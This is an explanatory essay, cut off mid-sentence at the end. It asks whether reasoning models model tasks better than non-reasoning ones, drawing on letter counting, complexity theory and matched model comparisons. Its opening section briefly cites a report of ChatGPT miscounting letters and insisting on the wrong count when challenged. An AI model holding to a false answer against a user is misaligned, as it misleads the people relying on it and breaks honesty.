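# Do reasoning models have a better model of a task than non-reasoning models with similar training data?

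## The question, and what "a better model of a task" can mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Since late 2024, companies have also offered reasoning models, which they train to write out their working before answering. Reasoning models score higher than ordinary ones in mathematics and science, and they often succeed at small clerical tasks, such as counting letters or records, where ordinary models fail. This success could come from a better model of the task, but it could also come from the far greater amount of text they write per question or the different examples they learned from.

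The standard example is counting the r's in "strawberry". In an August 2024 exchange reprinted in Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), ChatGPT answered two, and gave the same answer after the user spelled out the word and marked each r. In a transcript from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a reasoning model spelled out the word, found r's at the third, eighth and ninth letters and counted three, then went back and forth for several lines, writing that it had "always thought strawberry has two Rs". Such errors still occur. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes ChatGPT miscounting the e's in a word and insisting on the result.

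### Tokens, training and written steps

Language models receive text as tokens, which software makes by cutting the text into chunks that often contain several letters. According to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), "strawberry" typically becomes "st", "raw" and "berry", which hides the individual letters from the model. Each pass of the input through the network's layers produces one new token. A model that answers "two" straight away uses one pass for the answer, while a model that first writes thirty tokens of spelling uses thirty more, each of which can draw on the tokens produced earlier. Researchers call the computation used while answering test-time computation, and usually measure it in tokens.

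Training has two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the network into a useful assistant. For a reasoning model, post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to a primer by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek scored only final answers when it trained its reasoning model R1. The model got no credit for sound steps that led to a wrong answer, but it still developed long written reasoning.

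Distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger one, is cheaper than reinforcement learning. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights learned by distillation from larger models, while those with 32 and 235 billion went through reinforcement learning.

Non-reasoning models also write out steps. By 2024 developers were already training most models to work through hard problems in writing, according to *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, Understanding AI's article on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The term "reasoning model" therefore partly describes visible behaviour. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam, applies the term to any model that emits a separate stream of reasoning tokens before its visible answer, and notes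 that the others may still reason inside the answer itself.

### The inference and its most favourable statement

Many people draw a conclusion from the strawberry case that has roughly this form:

1. A reasoning model, working step by step, counts correctly where a non-reasoning model fails.
2. The two models had similar training data.
3. Between models with similar data, a difference in success reflects a difference in how well they model the task.
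4. So the reasoning model has a better model of the task.

Premise 1 is true often enough to be interesting, but not for every pair of models. When asked to count step by step, the ordinary model in *State Stream Transformer* spelled "strawberry" correctly but still answered two. In *REL* (2024), a small model trained on reasoning-style examples also spelled the word correctly, then listed its r's as "R-R-Y" and answered two, the same answer the plain model gave. Premise 2 is hard to check because companies rarely publish their training data. The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models can also blur. Epoch AI, for example, suspects that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok-3 on the output of reasoning models.

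The argument depends on premise 3, which is the doubtful one. If two equally competent clerks add up a long column of figures and only one has a pencil, that clerk will make fewer mistakes, but nobody would infer that he understands addition better.

In about April 2025, PapersToAGI, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, made a more careful case based on how reasoning models learn rather than on the count. The argument is that pretraining already favours general rules over memorised cases, because general rules need fewer and smaller weights, yet pretrained models still do poorly on material unlike their training data. In reinforcement learning on final answers, many different chains of steps can earn the same reward, so the model gains little by memorising any one of them, and training should strengthen the concept that the successful chains share. PapersToAGI cited reports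 that reasoning models handle unfamiliar problems with almost no loss, and asked whether their internal representations are more coherent and less dependent on statistical shortcuts.

The argument has a gap, because a reward based only on the final answer gives the same reward to a shortcut that happens to reach the right answer as to a sound derivation. Whether training favors coherent concepts therefore depends on how often shortcuts fail on the training problems, which is a property of the problems rather than of reinforcement learning.

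PapersToAGI predicted that hallucinations (false statements) should become rarer even when the model writes no steps, because inconsistent beliefs lead to wrong answers, which lose reward. The evidence since then is mixed. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared twelve models on three benchmarks and reported markedly more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long worked solutions. However, its listed prompts for question answering ask for steps first, so it does not quite test the prediction for answers given without steps. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that researchers still disagree. Some found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while others found that reinforcement learning often increases it even when imitation comes first.

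The best evidence on PapersToAGI's side comes from *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which measured direct recall of facts. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 63.5% to 69.9% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search queries. On SimpleQA, where scores were around 4 or 5%, two of the three models tested got slightly worse. These results show that reinforcement learning can bring out facts that a model previously failed to produce. But the training was designed to improve recall, so they don't show that training on mathematics improves a model's picture of everything else.

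### Four readings of "better"

"A better model of the task" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

It may mean only accuracy: the model gives more correct answers. The strawberry case shows this much, for one word.

A better model of a task may mean a better internal state before the model has written anything. The network has to represent the rules of the task and its current state, such as the running total in a count. This representation is the task model. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) define it strictly as a running summary to which every step so far contributes and which no single token in the text records. Their simplest example is a long row of identical items. Each item adds one to the total, but the total isn't written in any of them. A note made partway along cannot help much,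 because nothing distinguishes the item where it belongs from its neighbours. Written notes help more with counting the letters in "strawberry", since a model can spell the word out and number the letters.

A better model of a task can also mean a better procedure for working through it in writing. Someone who can multiply 347 by 86 on paper but not mentally knows something about multiplication, and a model that has learned to count the r's in a word by spelling it out, marking each r and keeping a tally has also acquired a skill. The skill lies in what the model writes and in its ability to follow what it has written. Its internal state right after reading the question may be no better than it was before the model learned the procedure.

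The most demanding reading is transfer, meaning that the skill survives a change of wording, symbols or convention. On 28 April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 the same question about "cranberry", and it answered two instead of three. A model can evidently answer a famous question, which has had many chances to enter the training data, without having a general method that works on other words.

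PapersToAGI's claim concerns internal state and transfer. The usual anecdotes support accuracy and, when the steps are on view, perhaps procedure.

### Four cells instead of two

The model that answered "three" differs from the model that answered "two" in its training and in the steps it wrote. To separate their effects, an experimenter needs to test all four combinations of training and written steps. The accuracies in this table are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

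| | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| **No reasoning training** | 40% | 70% |
| **Reasoning training** | 45% | 90% |

The usual comparison is between an ordinary model answering directly (40%) and a reasoning model writing steps (90%). This changes both the model and whether it writes steps, so the 50-point gap shows only a difference in accuracy.

The left-hand column is evidence about internal state. Neither model writes steps there, so the trained model's 5-point lead must come from something the network does before it writes. A null result in this column would be weaker evidence, since a network might hold the right count internally and fail to output it. The top row shows that writing steps adds 30 points for a model without special training. The right-hand column, where both models write steps, is evidence about procedure, and the trained model leads by 20 points. Some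 of that lead may carry over from its better direct answers, and some may come simply from writing more, so a fair test of procedure also has to hold the number of tokens equal. Testing transfer requires the whole table twice, once for the familiar task and once for an altered version.

In symbols, let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model answering directly, B the ordinary model with steps, C the trained model answering directly and D the trained model with steps. Then

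D − A = (C − A) + (B − A) + [(D − C) − (B − A)],

or 50 = 5 + 30 + 15. The last term is the extra value that steps acquire once a model has had the training. Because of it, no single figure gives "the share due to steps". Add the training first and the steps account for 45 of the 50 points; add the steps first and they account for 30.

The left-hand column is hard to fill because many models write out their working even when an experimenter asks for the answer alone (a requested answer). Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to show no working under any circumstances, but a third of the replies on grade-school mathematics were still long. The experimenter can prevent this with a forced answer, which means writing the opening of the model's reply and cutting the reply off a few tokens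 later, 16 in most of their tests.

The measured gain from written steps depends a good deal on whether the direct answers used for comparison are requested or forced. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 percentage points from written steps on competition mathematics when compared with requested answers, and 16.0 points when compared with forced ones. In a check of 20 published comparisons, only four had constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, models could still write out steps in answers that were meant to have none.

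The same problem affects attempts to make reasoning models answer directly. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt to skip the long preliminary reasoning, and found that the models did at least as well without it when they had enough attempts at each problem. But they still wrote out solutions, so the result falls somewhere between the two columns.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* comes closest to filling in the table with real models. It compares Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first with 3.7's extended reasoning off and then with it on, and expresses each improvement as the extra pretraining computation 3.5 would have needed to match it. The total improvement is very roughly tenfold, divided about evenly between training and test-time computation. Epoch AI acknowledges that this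 split assumes 3.7 is simply 3.5 with reasoning training added, and that 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even with extended reasoning off, so the "training" half includes some effect of writing more. The comparison also doesn't measure 3.5 separately with and without steps, so the even split reflects only one of the two possible orders of adding training and test-time computation.

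### What each kind of matched pair holds fixed

Few studies fill all four cells. Most compare a matched pair, meaning two models or settings with something important in common. What we can conclude from the comparison depends on what the two share.

Hybrid models offer the cleanest match because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. *Entertain, then Cancel* explains that in Qwen3, the "off" setting differs only by an empty block where the reasoning would go. Dai and Fan assembled 77 such on/off pairs, keeping only those in which they could verify that reasoning had been switched off. Comparing the two settings can also show where reasoning steps do harm. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tests Qwen3 models on trivia questions in both settings and isolates the questions they answer correctly without reasoning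 but incorrectly with it.

The switch cannot test the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both settings. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that in its own comparison, Claude with reasoning off is not the base model from which Anthropic built it. The effect of the training is easily confused with the effect of the written reasoning, as one retraction shows. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) at first claimed that reasoning training makes models worse at a certain restrained warmth in emotional conversation, because three reasoning models scored below different chat models. It withdrew the claim when eleven models with a switch showed no effect. This was right, since the original comparison mixed in every other difference between the models. But the null result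 applies only to the written steps. Reasoning training might still have that effect, because the switch cannot detect it.

Comparing sibling checkpoints does vary the training, because a developer gives one pretrained parent two different courses of post-training. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares two such siblings, the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3.1, on logic problems. It also calls its two Qwen3 models siblings, but lists one at 80 billion weights and the other at 30 billion, and models of different sizes cannot share a parent. Siblings share their pretraining, but little else is certain to be the same. On medical questions, *Medmarks* (2026) found that reasoning versions usually beat their instruction-tuned siblings, but did worse on almost every dataset in the Ministral family. It could not determine whether the cause was forgetting, poor training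 or post-training data that had diverged too far. The choice of sibling also matters. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares distilled models with instruction-tuned versions rather than raw pretrained ones, so that a general ability to follow instructions is not mistaken for reasoning.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) matched training data more closely than any other study, and so came nearest to making premise 2 true by construction. They had a single hybrid teacher answer the same prompts twice, with reasoning on and off, and trained students from the same pretrained parents on one set of answers or the other. Only the written steps differed. At 7 billion weights, the students trained on steps scored 66.3% on open-ended mathematics, against 45.0% for the others. But these students also write steps when tested, which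 makes their answers 7 to 15 times as long, so the comparison still runs along the diagonal of the table, where the training and the use of steps at test time both change.

Testing one model before and after reinforcement learning isolates the effect of that stage of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before the training and right after it, then let the earlier version try each one 64 times. The earlier version solved 23.5% of them on its first try and all 29 at least once. For these problems, the training mainly made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach. This gain in accuracy is hardly evidence that the model learned a new concept, though 29 easy problems and one small model already specialised in mathematics cannot settle the general case.

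Comparing successive commercial models holds almost nothing fixed. Outsiders have to guess even which base model a reasoning model came from. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, but that o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* uses synthetic tasks because undisclosed pretraining data make it hard to tell which training stage caused which effect. Comparisons across model families are no better controlled. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models with built-in reasoning, such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5, recalled facts more reliably when they reasoned, while models that were only prompted to reason in steps, such as Gemma 3, showed mixed results. This may mean that the training matters, but the families also differ in size and data, and the study calls the pattern only suggestive.

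Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one can mislead even when their training history is published. For example, DeepSeek released R1 and its non-reasoning model V3 in the same period, but it had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 had already learned from a reasoning model.

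## What theory says written steps add

A hybrid model can miscount with reasoning switched off and count correctly with it on, even though its weights are the same. Part of the explanation is that nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

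If a model with 40 layers answers immediately, the chain of dependent operations leading to its answer can be at most 40 layers long. A longer question adds more parallel computation but doesn't lengthen this chain. Writing tokens before the answer removes this limit, because each token starts another pass and can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A model that writes thirty tokens before its answer makes 31 passes, so it can use up to 31 × 40 = 1,240 layers in sequence.

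The steps don't have to be written. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers, which repeatedly run their internal activations through the same layers without writing anything, can reproduce every deterministic computation that written steps make possible, in the same number of iterations. So, at least in theory, the gain comes from additional sequential computation, and writing is one way to get it.

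### Spelling out "strawberry"

A model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters, so it can know that the token "berry" contains two r's only if it learned this in training. To count the r's in "strawberry" without written steps, it has to recall that "st", "raw" and "berry" contain zero, one and two r's, and add these up in a single forward pass.

Written steps divide up the work. The model first recalls the spelling and writes it out, so each letter usually becomes a separate token that later passes can attend to. It can then go through the letters and number the r's. Each new number depends only on the previous number and the current letter, and the model copies the last number as its answer. It can still make a mistake at any stage, even after spelling the word correctly.

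Seeing a word's individual letters is not enough for models to count them reliably in a direct answer. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested this on 500 words by feeding each word in as separate letters, and the models did about as well as before, or worse. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenization does not explain the failures. That is a little too strong, because models rarely see words in this form during training and could handle them badly for that reason alone. However, the same models classified the sentiment of film reviews only slightly less well when the reviews were fed in letter by letter. When Xu and Ma had GPT-4o reason before answering, it solved all their word tasks perfectly, so much of the benefit of spelling a word out probably comes from the tallying that follows.

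### What a single pass can compute

Theorists study what a transformer can never do in one pass by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from one or more others. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

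A single pass can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits the network uses for each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof, which builds a small circuit to compute each operation in a layer and then connects these circuits in order. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has constant depth. It needs majority gates because attention computes averages.

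Written steps raise the limit, by an amount that depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve on inputs of length n after writing t(n) tokens, and prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left half means that if a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can do a task in t(n) steps, some transformer can do it with about t(n) written tokens. The right half means that if a transformer can do a task with about t(n) written tokens, a Turing machine can do it with about t(n) + log n cells of memory.

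| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that need logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Among other things, anything a finite automaton can do |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A few steps on a long input therefore add little. Kolaitis and Sengupta give a tighter bound for the logarithmic case, which keeps it inside TC0.

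A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves among a fixed number of states. An automaton with 120 states can track the order of five coloured cups through a list of n swaps, because five cups can be arranged in 120 ways. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a transformer simulates the automaton by writing one token for each state the automaton passes through. At each step, attention looks up the next swap by its position in the input, and the feed-forward network applies it to the order recorded in the latest token. The transformer writes about n tokens in total, and each forward pass only has to apply one swap.

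A model that answers at once must compose all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the layers allow. Most theorists believe that no other method would work in a fixed number of layers either. If a single pass could simulate every automaton, TC0 would equal the class NC1, which they think is larger, though nobody has proved it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still open as of August 2026 whether TC0 equals even P, a class thought to be much larger still.

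Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, found a similar contrast for more familiar problems, including arithmetic expressions and linear equations. They used circuit complexity to prove limits on what transformers can do when they answer directly, then proved what they can do when they write out steps.

The positive results depend on idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the others. They also assume that a position cannot attend to itself and that the normalisation between operations takes a slightly more general form than in real networks. Their upper limits hold without these assumptions. Some of the idealisation may be unnecessary, since Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine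 if there is no limit on the number of steps they write.

### Why these theorems do not forbid counting

Counting is easier than following swaps because the order of the items doesn't matter, and majority gates are well suited to it. For example, "strawberry" can be written as the ten bits 0010000110, with a 1 for each r. To test for at least three 1s, a circuit can add five extra 1s and feed all fifteen bits to a majority gate, which outputs 1 if at least eight of them are 1s. There are 3 + 5 = 8, so it outputs 1. To test for at least four, the circuit adds three extra 1s instead. Now the threshold is seven of thirteen and there are only six 1s, so the gate outputs 0, and the count must be exactly three. A circuit can run such a test for every possible total at the same time, so its depth stays constant however long the input is, and counting belongs to TC0.

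A transformer can do something similar with attention. If an attention head attends equally to all ten letters and reads 1 at each r and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.3. Multiplying this by the length of the word gives the count. So once a network has the letters, no theorem about TC0 rules out counting them in one pass. These theorems also concern how difficulty grows with length, and a ten-letter word is short.

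The precision of the numbers inside the network also limits counting. If the network stores the average with b bits, it can distinguish at most 2^b values, so some neighbouring counts will look the same once the input is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough for sums across positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a fixed number of bits, a single pass is limited to AC0, a class of circuits that cannot compute even a majority. Deployed models do use a fixed number of bits, so if the theory fits them, they must lose count at some input length when answering directly, though the theory doesn't specify that length.

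The length of the list of numbers that represents each token, called the embedding size, may matter too. Xu and Ma cite a theorem by Yehudai and colleagues (2024) that embedding size limits how well a transformer can count letters, with accuracy falling as a word contains more distinct letters. Roughly, a network can keep separate totals if each kind of item has its own direction, but when there are more kinds than numbers in the list, the directions overlap and the totals mix. Xu and Ma varied the number of distinct letters while holding word length fixed, and found no clear effect on GPT-4o. This isn't surprising, since English has 26 letters and large models use lists of thousands of numbers. The limit seems more relevant to counting many different words in a long document.

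Long runs of the same token cause a different problem. Dai and Fan cite Barbero and colleagues (2024), who traced errors in counting and copying to a collapse in how transformers represent repeated tokens. Suppose, as a simple case, that attention spreads evenly over n positions, all identical except for a marker at the start. The marker's share of the average is 1/n, which is the only information about the length. Adding one item reduces that share by 1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)), which is about 0.009 at ten positions, 0.0001 at a hundred and 0.000001 at a thousand. This difference soon becomes smaller than the network's rounding error.

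### How errors add up over many steps

Step-by-step counting has its own weakness, which is that every step has to go right. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied models that count records scattered through a long text. With reasoning on, the models list the records one at a time. Suppose there are N records and each step fails with probability g, independently of the others. The chance that one step succeeds is 1 − g, and the chance that all of them succeed is the product of N such factors:

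accuracy = (1 − g)^N.

With g = 0.02 and N = 20, accuracy is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With g = 0.05 it falls to about 36%.

| Failure rate per step | 5 records | 20 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

When Ng is small, the formula is close to 1 − Ng. Shan and colleagues let the failure rate g depend on the length of the text, since a record is harder to find in longer text. A small increase in g then lowers accuracy a lot at high counts, which could explain why their reasoning models still got worse on long passages.

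The formula also affects what we can infer from a gap between two models' scores. Suppose both follow the same procedure, but one makes an error on 5% of steps and the other on 2%. On 20 records they score 36% and 67%. This gap comes from their different error rates per step, but it could easily be mistaken for a difference in whether they understand counting.

The formula only requires that each step fail with probability g when all earlier steps have succeeded, which is a weaker assumption than independence. This is enough because what happens after the first failure doesn't change the chance of a perfect run. But the failure rate probably varies between passages. If g is 0 for half of all passages and 0.04 for the other half, the average is still 0.02, but accuracy on 20 records is 72% instead of 67%. Some runs with errors also end in the right total, for example when a model misses one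 record and counts another twice.

A larger complication is that reasoning models often recheck their work, which Shan and colleagues leave out of their analysis of the written steps. If checking repaired half of all slips, a 2% failure rate would in effect become 1%, and accuracy on 20 records would rise from 67% to 82%. But checking can do harm, as when the reasoning model in *The First Impression Problem* counted three r's and then began to doubt that count. The formula is best seen as a rough baseline for a model that goes through the list once.

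### Why identical items are harder

The argument so far assumes that the model can find the next thing to count. The letters in "strawberry" differ, and a written copy of the word shows where each r is. Scattered records differ in content, so a model that has just listed the record for one city can look for the next. Dai and Fan argue that a row of identical items has no such differences to help the model keep its place. A model that has written "40 so far" while counting a long row of a's must find the forty-first, which is identical to the fortieth and the forty-second.

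Numbering the items in writing doesn't obviously help. A model can easily produce "1 a, 2 a, 3 a", but to stop at the right point it must determine how many a's are left. A person with a pencil would tick off each item, but a language model can't mark its input and can only add text after it.

However, the items do differ in position, and the transformer in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction finds each input symbol by position alone, so it can handle identical items. Dai and Fan's argument therefore depends on the assumption that trained models can't locate one position among many identical ones reliably enough, and it doesn't prove a limit on transformers in general. There is some evidence for the assumption. Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy a row of identical items, not to count it, and both made mistakes beyond a few hundred items.

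If the argument is right, written steps should help much more with letters and scattered records than with identical items. Dai and Fan's comparison fits this, since turning reasoning on produced no median gain in how far models could count.

### From possible weights to trained ones

The theorems refute premise 3 of the original argument as a general principle. A transformer can fail at a task in a single pass and succeed with the same weights when it writes steps. Because the weights are the same, the network's state right after reading the question is also the same. So a reasoning model's success at counting with written steps does not entail that it has a better task model than an ordinary model, though it may have one.

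The theorems don't show the opposite either. They compare transformers with and without written steps, and don't cover how further training changes a transformer. They concern the difference between the columns of the four-cell table, and leave open whether reasoning training improves direct answers.

These results also do not settle what any trained model does. A proof that a single pass cannot solve a problem applies to all weights that meet its assumptions, including trained ones. But a proof that written steps make a problem solvable shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point and suggest studying how reinforcement learning might help models use their steps. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) studied learning on small problems. It trained models to develop their own intermediate steps for deciding whether one point in a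 network can be reached from another, giving them only final answers to learn from. This took a curriculum that combined components, none of which was sufficient alone.

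## Matched comparisons on counting and character tasks

If written steps work by giving a model more passes and a record to look back at, they should help most on tasks that the model can break into pieces and write down one at a time. We can check this against three studies from 2026, which compare models with and without reasoning on handling single characters, counting records scattered through a long text, and counting rows of identical items. Reasoning greatly raised scores for characters and records, but the typical model gained nothing for identical items.

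### Characters inside tokens

*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) has 1,700 questions across ten tasks that require a model to handle the characters inside its tokens but little other reasoning. In keystroke decoding, the model gets a typing log with backspaces and must give the final text, so "c, a, r, backspace, t" becomes "cat". In Gomoku, a board game won by placing five stones in a row, the model reads a board written as lines of letters and reports the result.

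Their most closely matched pair of large models is DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a pretrained base model. The token counts below are averages per answer, and those for the keystroke and Gomoku tasks cover both versions of each task.

| Task | V3 correct | R1 correct | V3 tokens | R1 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes: typing a word out letter by letter | 86% | 95% | 21 | 2,102 |
| Keystrokes: decoding a log with backspaces | 0% | 94% | 21 | 2,102 |
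| Masking digits in private numbers | 54% | 96% | 241 | 3,216 |
| Gomoku, horizontal and vertical lines | 53% | 93% | 2,213 | 13,801 |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 30% | 81% | 2,213 | 13,801 |
| Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30% | 43% | 814 | 14,971 |
| Restoring text with swapped characters | 70% | 77% | 1,366 | 10,151 |
| Reading a small game map (FrozenLake) | 93% | 99% | 289 | 1,010 |
| Producing an aligned table | 41% | 24% | 425 | 15,281 |

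The keystroke result shows the same pattern as the strawberry case on a larger scale. V3 used about 21 tokens per answer, too few to work through the log, and never decoded one correctly. R1 used a hundred times as many tokens and was right 94% of the time. The two models differ in both training and written steps, which puts them in diagonally opposite cells of the four-cell table, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

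Gomoku is a different kind of comparison because V3 also wrote out its work, using more than 2,200 tokens per board. It still classified only 30% of the diagonal boards correctly, which is about what guessing would give if the three possible results (black has won, white has won, nobody has won) are equally common. Writing out steps was evidently not enough, so R1 either wrote better steps or benefited from writing six times as many. In the examples that Hou and colleagues print, V3 misreads the board because one token covers several squares, while R1 first breaks each token into single letters. R1 does this inefficiently, and in one case used over 12,000 tokens to split up a simple row.

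The cipher scores understate R1's lead over V3. A long message counts as wrong if a single letter is wrong, and R1 got only 43% of messages perfect. But it got nearly every letter right. Its answers averaged 0.96 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, while V3's averaged 0.56.

The two models perform similarly on some character tasks. In the FrozenLake task, both correctly answered every question about how many of a given element the map contains. V3 lost a few points, all on questions about where things are.

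Table alignment is the exception to the general pattern. R1 filled in more cells correctly than V3 (78% against 69%) but aligned a smaller share of its tables. Hou and colleagues may not have scored the two models on the same number of tables, since R1's alignment score of 23.9% can't be a whole number of tables out of 100, while V3's can. The drop also doesn't recur elsewhere. GPT-5 aligned more tables than GPT-4 (36% against 21%), and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, aligned more when it reasoned for longer.

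### Less reasoning, and smaller models

o4-mini's effort setting lets users vary the amount of reasoning within one model. Switching from high effort to low cut its token use on diagonal Gomoku boards from about 15,300 to 2,300, and its accuracy from 97% to 42%. On ciphers, accuracy fell from 38% to 14%. Hou and colleagues conclude that a reasoning model with too few tokens becomes blind to characters again.

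Some tasks hardly suffered when o4-mini used fewer tokens. At low effort, with a third of the tokens, it decoded 95% of the typing logs in the keystroke task, down from 97%. V3 and GPT-4 both scored zero on that task. With a quarter of the tokens, o4-mini's masking score fell from 88% to 86%. A short log needs a few hundred tokens of working, and the rest seem to be spare. A Gomoku board has 225 squares and many possible lines, so a tight budget leaves part of it unchecked.

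The smaller models did much worse, and reasoning training didn't reliably help them. Hou and colleagues compared two distilled models, trained on R1's worked solutions, with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

| Task | 7B ordinary | 7B distilled | 32B ordinary | 32B distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes: typing a word out | 2% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Reading a Sokoban map | 29% | 11% | 37% | 69% |
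| Reading a FrozenLake map | 33% | 18% | 47% | 80% |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 30% | 16% | 35% | 27% |
| Restoring text with swapped characters | 0% | 0% | 12% | 1% |

With 7 billion weights, the distilled model answered 11% of Sokoban questions correctly using about 2,800 tokens per question, while the ordinary model answered 29% correctly using 41. With 32 billion weights, distillation nearly doubled the map scores but lowered scores on the Gomoku and garbled-text tasks. Hou and colleagues suggest that a small model cannot keep track of characters well enough for long reasoning to correct its errors, so the extra text only adds noise.

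The 7B result is weaker evidence against reasoning training than it looks, because the comparison doesn't establish that both models were built from the same pretrained model. The paper calls the ordinary 7B model the distilled model's "base model", but the ordinary model had already been instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5 also has a version specialised in mathematics. If the distilled model was built from that version, its trouble with maps could come from that starting point rather than from learning to reason.

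Hou and colleagues also forced this distilled 7B model to reason for an exact number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384, on biological sequences of length 20. They inserted the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop early and cut it off when it ran over. Its score, which measures how similar its answer is to the right one rather than the share of correct answers, rose up to 512 tokens, stayed level between 1,024 and 2,048, and then fell. They describe this as an inverted U, and other work on long reasoning has found similar curves. In the main test the same model got none of the biological sequences exactly right, so the curve shows wrong answers getting closer to the right one and then further from it. The method may also have contributed to the decline, since inserting "Wait" after the model has finished could lead it to change a good answer.

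### Records scattered through a text

Shan and colleagues tested a task closer to office work. They took essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserted between 1 and 20 sentences, each giving one city's score in an invented audit. The model had to count the inserted sentences. Passages ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and every model got the same passages with reasoning on and off, 30 for each combination of count and length. Ten of the twelve comparisons each switch reasoning on and off within a single hybrid model. The other two, GLM and Ministral, compare separately trained reasoning and non-reasoning versions.

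Without reasoning, accuracy fell quickly as the number of records rose. In the shortest passages, median accuracy across the twelve groups was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Reasoning raised every group's accuracy, by 28 to 63 percentage points averaged over all counts and lengths. With five records in 1,000 tokens, GLM improved from 20% to 100% and the small Gemma-4-E4B from 37% to 100%. The larger Gemma-4-31B already scored 100% without reasoning.

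Some of the gain from reasoning disappeared on longer passages. With five records in 20,000 tokens, Gemma-4-E4B rose only from 33% without reasoning to 43% with it, while Gemma-4-26B still rose from 43% to 93%. This fits the earlier formula, in which small error rates per record add up.

For direct answers, Shan and colleagues suggest a different source of error. Suppose the network forms an estimate of the count that is right on average but blurred, and that the blur grows in proportion to the count. The answer is right when the estimate falls within half a unit of the truth. If s is the standard deviation of the blur for one record and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

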